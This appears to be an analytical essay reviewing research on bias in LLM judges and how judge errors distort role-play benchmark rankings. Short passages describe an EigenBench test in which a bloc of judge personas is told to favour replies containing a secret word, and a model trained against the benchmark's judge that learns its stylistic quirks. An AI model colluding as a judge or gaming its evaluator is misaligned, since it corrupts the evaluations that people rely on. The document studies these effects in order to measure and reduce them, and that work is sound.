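Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it, by changing how well they could do so. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by a person or another model and, in separate prompts, chose which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Further training in recognising their own summaries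 raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

The training could have changed something else, though. Judges slightly preferred the old models' summaries, so Panickssery and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the retrained models wrote better ones. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and those models showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. That result is harder to interpret because both scores measure how confidently a model picks one of two texts, so any training that makes a model more confident could raise them together.

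Another test showed the judge each summary with a label naming its author, sometimes falsely. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set. Authorship labels can therefore sway a judge, and a benchmark can easily remove them, though the style of a text is much harder to hide.

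### Familiar text

The second explanation relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If the N words that actually appear had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

Suppose a judge reads "Mind the wet step" and assigns the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The perplexity is 2.8, which means the judge was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generates text by selecting words it rates as likely.

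*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared judges' choices with human votes on pairs of Chatbot Arena replies. Four of the six open models tested favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) reply more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six chose their own replies about as often as another model's. If self-recognition were the main cause of self-preference, the judges' own replies should have had an extra advantage.

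GPT-4 is missing from this test because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain its perplexities. This is a serious gap because GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges in their study. They later found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but could compare those judges only with people, not with their own replies.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models from the same family. It used judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and no judge scored its own output. Judges favoured text from their own family. This text was also more predictable, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

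Familiarity doesn't necessarily cause 61% of the bias. Similar training could make a related model's text both more predictable to the judge and closer to what the judge favours. Awuni and colleagues point out that a proper test would vary how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that looks unrelated to it. Developers often train a new model (the student) on answers written by a stronger one (the teacher), and the student can pick up the teacher's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) define preference leakage as the advantage a student gets when the judge is its teacher or a model related to its teacher.

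To test whether a judge favours models trained on its answers, researchers trained copies of the same base model on 30,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. These three models then judged the trained copies, called students, in pairs. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. GPT-4o's student wins 50% on average, so GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above the average. Gemini's figure for its own student is also a fifth above that student's average. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two differences, 20%.

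With Mistral-7B as the base model, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini depended on how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training data | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote it | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote it | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote it | 2.8% |

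An extra generation of students barely weakened the effect, and the type of training mattered more. The score fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between answers that other models had written.

Recognition can't easily explain these results. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' answers, the judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the texts did differ. The judges evidently responded to differences that they couldn't use to identify the author.

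In role-play, a Claude judge could therefore favour a small model trained on Claude's stories, even if the model's name and developer give no hint of the connection. The risk may also be higher than average, because leakage was greater on subjective questions, such as writing tasks, than on mathematics. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues also found that self-preference depends on both response style and the data used in the judge's later training, though they left dialogue for future work.

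### Two changed words and a full rewrite

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone edits the answers.

| Cause | Change a few words in the judge's answer | Rewrite the rival's answer in the judge's style |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Bias falls | Bias falls, because both answers look like the judge's |
| Familiarity | Bias falls | Bias falls, because both answers are predictable |
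| Shared beliefs or taste | Little change | Bias remains |

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested both edits on multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, where each answer included a short explanation. It focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, so preferring its own answer was always a mistake.

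Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made judges less likely to choose it when it was wrong and the other model's answer was right. The improvement was modest. Kimi K2, for example, picked the right answer in 32.2% of such pairs, up from 28.8%. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited answers, and the edits affected judges much less when another model had written the answer. Across all pairs with one right answer, six of nine judges became more accurate, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

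Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The bias came back, and the judges also became better at telling which answer was originally theirs. The answers still differed in what they said about the story, and the judge chose the one it agreed with.

Some of that may reflect poor judging rather than self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for poor judging to this experiment, Llama 4 Scout still had an excess of 6 to 8 points, but two smaller judges had a negative excess.

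Style has its own effect on the stronger judges. In a further test, Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with an explanation written by the rival. The three strongest judges became more likely to pick the correct choice when it came with an explanation they had written.

### When the style is the performance

In role-play, unlike in a question about a story, the wording is a large part of what the judge should score. Suppose Bridie, the lighthouse keeper, says of the boat, "She's going nowhere in this wind". A synonym tool might change "wind" to "breeze", which makes her sound absurd. A full paraphrase might produce "The boat is unavailable because of the weather", which is accurate but no longer sounds like her.

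Li and colleagues' results show the same difficulty. When a separate model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting, such as lists, lowered it to 9.8%. Stripping stray formatting from a role-play transcript is probably harmless. But if removing style halves a judge's preference, the lost half could have been bias, fair appreciation of good dialogue, or both.

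A benchmark could check whether a judge's preference depends on style by rewriting the transcripts in a neutral style and having the judge compare them again. If the judge still prefers the same transcript, the preference probably depends on what the character did. If the preference disappears, people would have to compare the original transcripts to decide whether the style justified the preference.

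### A simulated user from the same family

The simulated user also writes part of every transcript. In Gong and colleagues' main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user and then judged the result. If the judge favours the familiar style of the user's lines, every tested model benefits about equally, so the ranking need not change.

The ranking could change if the simulated user and the judge favour the same style. For example, if Gemini plays both roles, a Gemini model being tested might write a consoling message that the user finds helpful, so the user thanks it and opens up. The judge would then see both a message it likes and a grateful reply, and the shared preference would count twice towards the score.

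The closest evidence comes from the Language Model Council, an emotional-intelligence test in which every model's reply competed against a reply by Qwen-1.5-32B. Qwen-1.5-110B unexpectedly came first, ahead of GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it benefited from competing against a smaller model from the same family. That is possible, but Qwen-1.5-72B, which is also larger than the 32B model, scored slightly below it. The evidence for role-play is weak at best, because the related model was an opponent rather than a user.

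A benchmark could test for the problem by running every conversation with two different user models and having a related and an unrelated judge score each version. Suppose a tested Gemini model gains four points from having a Gemini user when a Gemini judge scores it, but only one point when a Claude judge does. The three-point difference comes from combining a Gemini user with a Gemini judge. If unrelated models gain the same three points, the combination doesn't affect the ranking.

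### Barring a judge from scoring its family

The most obvious remedy is to avoid using a model to judge other models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues' data show how much difference this would make. The table shows the share of comparisons each family won, counting ties as half a win.

| Family | According to its own judge | According to the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
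| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Each row compares different judges' ratings of the same family's answers. Comparing one judge's ratings across families would mix bias with quality again, and would make Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair.

If Qwen were the only judge, excluding it from comparisons involving its own family would lower Qwen's score by 7.6 points. When all four judges vote, Qwen's average is 56.3%, so excluding its judge would lower it by only 1.9 points. The other families would lose between 0.8 and 2.1 points, so the gaps between families would hardly change. Zhao and colleagues also found that their rankings stayed much the same when they left out every comparison in which a model judged itself. Excluding judges from comparisons involving their own family therefore matters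 most when there are few judges, or when only some of the tested families have a judge.

Barring judges from scoring related models can introduce a new unfairness in rubric scoring. Suppose three judges would give the same transcript 80, 80 and 65. Most models would average 75, but a model related to the harshest judge would be scored only by the other two and average 80. The benchmark can correct for this by using the models that all three may score to estimate how harsh each judge is.

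Pairwise comparison avoids that problem but leaves fewer eligible judges, because each match excludes judges from either model's family. If a benchmark has three judges from three families, as EQ-Bench 4 might, a match between models from two of those families leaves only one. A rule based on family names also cannot exclude a judge whose output was secretly used to train the tested model.

### Panels and shared taste

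A judge panel combines the verdicts of several models, which dilutes each judge's preference for its own family but not the preferences all the judges share. If Claude, GPT and Gemini judges each add six points to their own family's scores, averaging the three reduces each family's bonus to two points. If all three add six points for lyrical prose, the average still includes all six, and adding more judges with the same taste wouldn't reduce the bonus. The panel would then agree in overrating a lyrical performance of a character who should be gruff.

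The Language Model Council is the largest test of a panel of judges on a task close to role-play. Twenty models each expanded five short scenarios into detailed personal dilemmas, then replied to all 100 dilemmas and judged the replies. Twelve of the models rated their own replies higher than the whole council did. The council's ranking of nine models correlated at 0.92 with a ranking from 102 human participants.

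The benefit over a good single judge is less clear. One member, DBRX, reached 0.917 alone. The council did separate the models better, with non-overlapping confidence intervals for 90.5% of model pairs, compared with 53.3% for the average judge. However, that figure treats all 20 judges' votes as independent evidence. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the votes on each comparison to one majority verdict, the figure fell to 73.7%, the same as Mistral Large alone. The full council also needs about 76,000 judgements, against 3,800 for one judge. The gains became small beyond roughly nine judges and 50 dilemmas.

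Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence a panel's votes contain. Nine models from seven families answered questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared them with the majority of 100 human answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula used earlier for overlapping rubric criteria, the panel was worth

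9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving accurate judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters. These were language-inference questions, but Kohli also found only two effective votes when judges chose between chatbot answers. A panel offers some protection against choosing a poor judge, since nobody knows in advance which judge will be best, and people running a role-play benchmark without an answer key may never find out.

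Judges from different developers may still favour similar writing. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, while both pairs that included Gemini had high scores. GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar writing, or Gemini may be the only one that strongly favours its students. The score can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is correct, a panel of GPT-4o and Llama would be little better than one judge.

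### Dropping criteria on which judges disagree

A benchmark could also remove the criteria on which its judges disagree most. This would probably reduce favouritism, but the evidence is indirect and comes from the finding that leakage was larger on subjective dimensions than on objective ones.

Dropping criteria on which judges disagree could also remove what the benchmark most needs to measure. In the delusion audit, graders agreed well on whether a chatbot referred the user to help, but barely at all on harmful advice, so this rule would keep the referral criterion and drop the one on harmful advice. The remaining criteria wouldn't necessarily be unbiased either, since judges that share a bias towards lyrical prose will agree when they score it.

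Sometimes judges disagree because a word has several reasonable meanings. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge kindness while playing 20 historical figures. The figures' judgements ranged from secular to religious, with Richard Feynman and Lenin near one end and Pope Francis at the other. The EigenBench method estimates these differences and keeps them in the model. A role-play benchmark could similarly publish separate rankings for different tastes, which would keep information that is lost when a criterion is deleted.

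### Recalibrating scores by consensus

Another approach keeps every judge but adjusts its verdicts towards those of the group. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers. They trained a small neural network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten. The network changes the size of each Elo update and replaces a plain win or loss with a probability. Its inputs measure how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge itself would give.

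On 100 new questions, recalibration reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63.4%. The average judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81, even though the training used no human ratings. Averaging all ten judges' original ratings gave a higher correlation, 0.89, so recalibration is most useful when a benchmark can't run all ten judges every time.

When Zhang and colleagues also removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more closely, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction. This suggests that agreement among judges is a poor measure of their accuracy.

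The judge's own answer would be awkward to get in role-play, because the judge would have to play Bridie too, and its conversation with a live user would soon diverge from the ones it was judging.

Li and colleagues tried simpler corrections on GPT-4's judgements of student models trained on its output. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student over the other model than the reverse. The gap was 17.8 points without correction, 18.3 with a changed prompt, 18.7 with paraphrasing and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. The best method estimated the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusted the scores afterwards, which cut the gap to 7.3. A role-play benchmark would need its own suitable examples to use this method.

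### Weighting judges by trust

EigenBench gives more weight to judges that other models rate highly. Each model judges the others' replies, and the software estimates how often judge i would pick model j's reply as the best of all. Call this T_ij. Model j's score is then

t_j = Σ_i t_i T_ij

The scores appear on both sides because a model's score is also its weight as a judge. Suppose A and B each give C 10% of their trust, and C gives itself 60%. A plain average would give C 27%. With trust weights, C's score has to satisfy

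t_C = 0.1(1 − t_C) + 0.6t_C

so t_C is 20%. The weighting has reduced the value of C's vote for itself. But if C gave itself 90%, its weighted score would be 50%, compared with 37% under a plain average. An extremely self-favouring judge can therefore gain from the very rule that was supposed to limit its influence.

The method also depends on kinder models being better judges of kindness. It worked fairly well on difficult science questions, where EigenBench ranked 15 models much as the answer key did (a rank correlation of 0.77) without using the key. But knowing the science helps with both answering and judging, whereas in the Language Model Council, how well models did on the dilemmas was only weakly related to how consistently they judged or how well they told other models apart. This doesn't directly test the judges' accuracy, but it is a reason to doubt that the models that perform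 best should have the most weight as judges.

Chang and colleagues compared the models with seven people, including some of the researchers, who judged kindness in single replies. The average distance between trust scores was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. However, the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is about 0.37, so on average the models were closer to people than people were to each other. Each person judged only around 50 scenarios, so some of the human disagreement is probably noise.

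Every comparison takes two replies, two written reflections and a verdict. Chang and colleagues say in their conference slides that the work grows with the cube of the number of models, so doubling the number of models makes the full procedure eight times as much work. They plan a version in which the work grows with the square.

Chang and colleagues also tested a bloc of judges that favours itself. Three ordinary personas competed with up to five identical ones told to use the secret word "plebeian" and to prefer replies that contained it. The bloc's scores rose quickly as it grew, although its members didn't always follow the instruction. Chang and colleagues expect that a bloc that followed the instruction more reliably would dominate once it had a majority. A prose style that several related models both write and prefer could have the same effect without anyone planning it.

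## How judge error passes into the ranking

Panels and the other remedies don't remove all of the judge's errors, and those that remain affect the ratings. Random errors largely cancel out because they favour one model in one comparison and its rival in the next, but systematic errors, or biases, accumulate because they favour the same model every time.

### More comparisons, same bias

Suppose a judge compares its own model with an equally good rival. The rival should win 50% of the comparisons, but the judge gives it only 45%. By the Elo formula, the judge's model then leads by

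400 log₁₀(0.55/0.45) = 35 points

The true gap is zero. The table shows the interval that a leaderboard would typically report, assuming independent comparisons without ties.

| Comparisons | Reported lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | −34 to 103 |
| 400 | 35 | 1 to 69 |
| 1,600 | 35 | 18 to 52 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 28 to 42 |

The interval still includes the true gap with 100 comparisons, but not with 400 or more. Further comparisons only make the wrong answer look more certain. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) calls such rankings "more confidently wrong".

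A judge bias of five percentage points could put the wrong model first on EQ-Bench 4, because the resulting 35-point bonus is larger than the 25-point lead at the top of the ranking in October 2026.

Random errors can also distort the ratings, though they don't change the expected order. If a judge picks the winner at random in a fifth of comparisons, the guesses pull win rates towards 50%, and a real gap of 100 points shrinks to about 79.

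### What a bootstrap interval leaves out

Many leaderboards calculate their confidence intervals by bootstrapping. The software draws a new set of comparisons at random from the real ones, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the ratings, repeats both steps many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much a rating depends on which comparisons happened to be in the data.

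A biased judge is just as biased in every resample, so the confidence interval doesn't account for the bias. This is why Arena-Hard's narrow margins of error didn't show how far Gemini 2.5 would fall when the judge changed.

Bootstrapping individual comparisons also treats them as independent, even when they share a transcript. Suppose a new model plays 45 scenarios once each, and the judge compares each transcript with those of five equally strong opponents. If the 225 results were independent, the margin of error would be about ±45 points. If results that share a transcript correlate at 0.5, the 225 results are equivalent to only 75 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for overlapping rubric criteria. The margin is then about ±79 points.

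A better bootstrap resamples whole scenarios, keeping all the comparisons from each scenario together. Kargi and Salinas acknowledge that their bootstrap doesn't group comparisons by prompt. Resampling scenarios also accounts for chance in which scenarios the designers chose, but not for types of scenario they never wrote.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that every report state which kinds of randomness its intervals cover. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias can make the worse one look better.

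### An order that the data don't settle

Some intervals are too wide to support a ranking even without these extra sources of error. In RP-Bench's human vote on whole dialogues, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.7, ranked first of 20 models, starts at 1416, and the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked last, ends at 1546, so the two intervals overlap.

Two models can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. If the errors in the two ratings are independent and roughly normal, there is about a 96% chance that Opus is better than Flash. The middle of the ranking is much less certain. The second model leads the sixth by only 18 points, and by the same calculation the chance that it is better is about 55%. It would take roughly 1,400 direct comparisons to show that an 18-point lead wasn't just luck, and the whole vote had 434.

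Even very many votes may not settle which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of comparisons whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each comparison's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and refitted the ratings to confirm that the leader changed.

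In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two votes changed which model ranked first. The second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it moved ahead of another version of GPT-4. With model judges, removing nine of 49,938 verdicts changed the leader.

This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never matter. It is still a useful check on how close the ranking is, and it takes only a few minutes on a laptop. Anyone running a role-play benchmark could use it to find the transcripts that decided first place and have people read them.

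MT-Bench's ranking was more robust. Huang, Shen and colleagues had to remove 40 of its 2,400 verdicts from model judges, or 1.7%, to change the leader. They suggest that its carefully designed questions help, but it also compared only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

### Cycles and the choice of opponents

A single rating per model can't represent a cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often such cycles occur in comparisons of answers to general requests. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences as a judge formed a cycle on 4% to 8.5% of requests, most often when all three models were close in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences did so on 21% to 23%.

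These inconsistencies mostly disappeared in the averages. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle in their average results. The win rates still didn't fit on a single scale, so a ranking based on wins against one opponent depended on which opponent was used. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. A shortcut that picks opponents by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible ranks did almost as well, which is encouraging for EQ-Bench 3 because it uses a similar procedure.

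Bradley-Terry averages over inconsistent results, so its ratings depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose every pair of models is compared the same number of times. A wins half of its comparisons with B and half with C, but B beats C 70% of the time. A and B get equal ratings if they are the only models in the pool, but B is rated above A if C is included.

| Models in the pool | B's lead over A (points) |
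|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| A, B and C | 47 |
| A, B and five models identical to C | 104 |

A and B's results against each other never change. B pulls ahead because it does well against C, and each copy of C adds more of the same evidence. Removing the copies would shrink B's lead. Such pools are plausible because developers often release several similar versions of a model.

Repeated scenarios can have the same effect. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare 17 models on the 500 Arena-Hard requests, and Gemini itself came first. They then added copies of requests on which Gemini had done badly. After 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, although no model had changed.

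Their alternative treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses requests that separate the models and two others choose models to compete. Exact copies of a request don't affect the resulting ratings, and Gemini stayed first even with 500 copies. This is a drawback when repetition is informative, as it can be. If half of a benchmark's intended users want romance, many similar romance scenarios may be appropriate, and discounting them would give rarer requests too much weight.

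### Rankings checked against right answers

Despite these errors, a judged ranking can be nearly right. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five benchmarks with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. Between 10 and 27 models answered the questions in their own words. A judge without the answer key chose between two answers at a time, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned its choices into a ranking.

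With OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ranking on four of the benchmarks ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from their accuracy. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, the judge's own accuracy was 4.9%. Its comparisons still ordered 80% of model pairs correctly, compared with 62% when it marked each answer right or wrong. The comparisons of two other weak judges ordered only 58% and 62% of pairs correctly, not much better than chance.

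In almost 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness. To see how much this mattered, Remeli and Hardt extended the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j + w·x))

Here x records differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and whether each answer came from the judge's own model family. The weights w estimate how strongly these features influence the judge. Correcting for these features changed the ranking only slightly.

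The style result is reassuring, but the self-preference result is weaker than it looks. Each fit used a single judge, so a model's membership in the judge's family never changed within a fit, and the fit can't separate a family bonus of 35 points from 35 points of real strength. The uncorrected ranking is better evidence because it already matched accuracy closely, so any bonus was probably small compared with most of the gaps between models.

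*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines the problem of separating bias from quality using only comparisons. It found a strong bias towards longer answers in cheap judges but none in frontier ones, so benchmark designers have to test their own judge before applying a correction.

Remeli and Hardt then looked at what decided the comparisons that correctness couldn't settle. One factor was "echo", where a model gives its final answer but keeps writing, repeating itself or inventing new questions and answering them. On one benchmark, 65% of all answers had this fault, and the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 98% for a very small Qwen model.

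One experiment tested whether echo (repeated text) affected the verdict by adding it to one answer in each of 500 pairs without it. The judge, OpenAI's o3, originally chose the first answer 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when echo was added to the first answer and rose to 81% when it was added to the second. Echo had no clear effect when exactly one answer was correct, but that test used only 108 pairs.

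Models that echoed more also tended to be less accurate, so penalising echo helped rank them correctly. Even when Remeli and Hardt kept only the comparisons in which neither answer was more correct, the ranking matched the order by accuracy for 84% of model pairs.

This result probably doesn't transfer fully to role-play, because correct answers anchored the ranking here and role-play has none. A judge may rely throughout on polish or length, neither of which necessarily means a better performance. For example, a polished portrayal of Bridie could be worse than a gruff one.

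The tested models also ranged from very small to frontier ones, and in the main analysis Remeli and Hardt dropped models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. On one benchmark, putting dropped models back lowered the agreement only slightly, but large differences in ability make a ranking easier to get right. A judge can't use echo, for instance, to help separate two top models if neither model echoes. The study is good evidence that judge errors needn't ruin a ranking of very different models, but weak evidence about the order of the best role-players.

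### Calibrating ratings against people

Another approach is to measure how far ratings from a model judge usually are from human ones and widen the intervals accordingly. Kargi and Salinas do this with conformal prediction, which sets the interval for a new case from the errors in past ones. They apply it after their correction for margins of victory.

In their tests, they took 27 models with both kinds of rating and divided each model's error by its bootstrap standard error. For a 90% interval, they used the 26th smallest of these 27 ratios, which we can call q. A new model's interval is then

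judged rating ± q × bootstrap standard error

If the multiplier q is 3 and the standard error is 13 points, the interval is ±39 points. An ordinary 90% bootstrap interval would be only ±21 points, because it does not account for the usual disagreement between judge models and people.

The intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge. Correcting for margins first reduced their typical widths from 132 to 261 points down to 74 to 143. Even the narrowest of these, at ±37 points, was too wide to confirm a 25-point lead.

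The intervals also depend on the calibration data. When Kargi and Salinas reused q on newer Chatbot Arena data, the intervals contained only 71% of the human ratings, and 82% on French conversations. Recalculating q with human ratings from the new data raised both figures to about 94%. A role-play benchmark would therefore need reliable human ratings of its own for a few dozen models. RP-Bench has human ratings for 20 models, each uncertain by about 200 points in either direction. The method also doesn't remove a judge's bias towards models from its own family.

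Checklist benchmarks can use a simpler correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels on a sample of items to estimate how often the judge passes good items and fails bad ones, then uses those rates to adjust the overall score.

This correction can widen a false gap between models if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose a judge scores itself and a rival, and each satisfies 80% of the items. The judge passes 90% of the satisfied items for both, but it wrongly passes 30% of the rival's failures and 50% of its own. The raw scores are 78% for the rival and 82% for the judge. If the benchmark corrects both with the rival's error rates, the scores become 80% and 86.7%, so the gap grows from 4 points to 6.7. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends that benchmarks justify any calibration shared between models.

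### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can benefit from random error by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies did this on Chatbot Arena. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4. LMArena denied any favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said that every developer could test multiple versions if capacity allowed.

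If all the versions are equally good and their ratings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of s, the highest rating exceeds the true rating on average by about 0.56s with two versions, 1.54s with ten, 2.0s with 27 and 2.25s with 50.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their company, Cohere, to LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise, but a developer who published only the higher score would still gain from that noise.

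The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions and, elsewhere, about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrived. If each of 50 equally strong versions had 3,000 votes, the rule above would give about 14 points, so LMArena's figure is plausible for the part of the gain due to luck.

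In practice, though, versions usually differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and random error has a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring version will score about 45 points above the average, with 36 of those points due to better quality and 9 to luck. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, but a competitor that tests only one version misses both gains, so the leaderboard partly rewards the number of attempts.

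A role-play benchmark with a fixed judge collects no new votes that could correct a lucky score. Anyone can run EQ-Bench 3's public code privately. If the rating error is about 18 points, as in the repository's sample output, privately testing ten equally good versions of a model and publishing the best would raise its rating by about 28 points on average. At EQ-Bench's prices, the pairwise judging would cost $100 to $200. The benchmark's maintainers could remove the gain from luck by running the chosen model again on new conversations, but the model would keep any advantage from matching the judge's preferences.

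### Training for a known judge

Training can make that advantage much larger. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 Elo points against the same opponent. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

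LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has a fixed set of requests, a model judge and no human votes, so the gain isn't evidence about Chatbot Arena. Many role-play benchmarks also have fixed scenarios and a model judge, which makes the result more relevant to them. But the experiment tested training on similar requests, and training on the judge's own verdicts could have a different effect.

A developer could train a model to win comparisons by using the benchmark's judge to reward it during training. If the judge overrates lyrical prose, the model would learn to write every character lyrically, even a gruff lighthouse keeper. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained to win comparisons, so their reassuring results may not hold for such models.

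The choice of scenarios can also influence model development. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, each new model was optimised for the highest Elo rating, and the models gradually specialised in whichever skill the original prompts tested most. A role-play benchmark can make such specialisation harder by keeping some scenarios private. The judge's preferences are harder to hide, because any developer with access to the same model can have it compare drafts.
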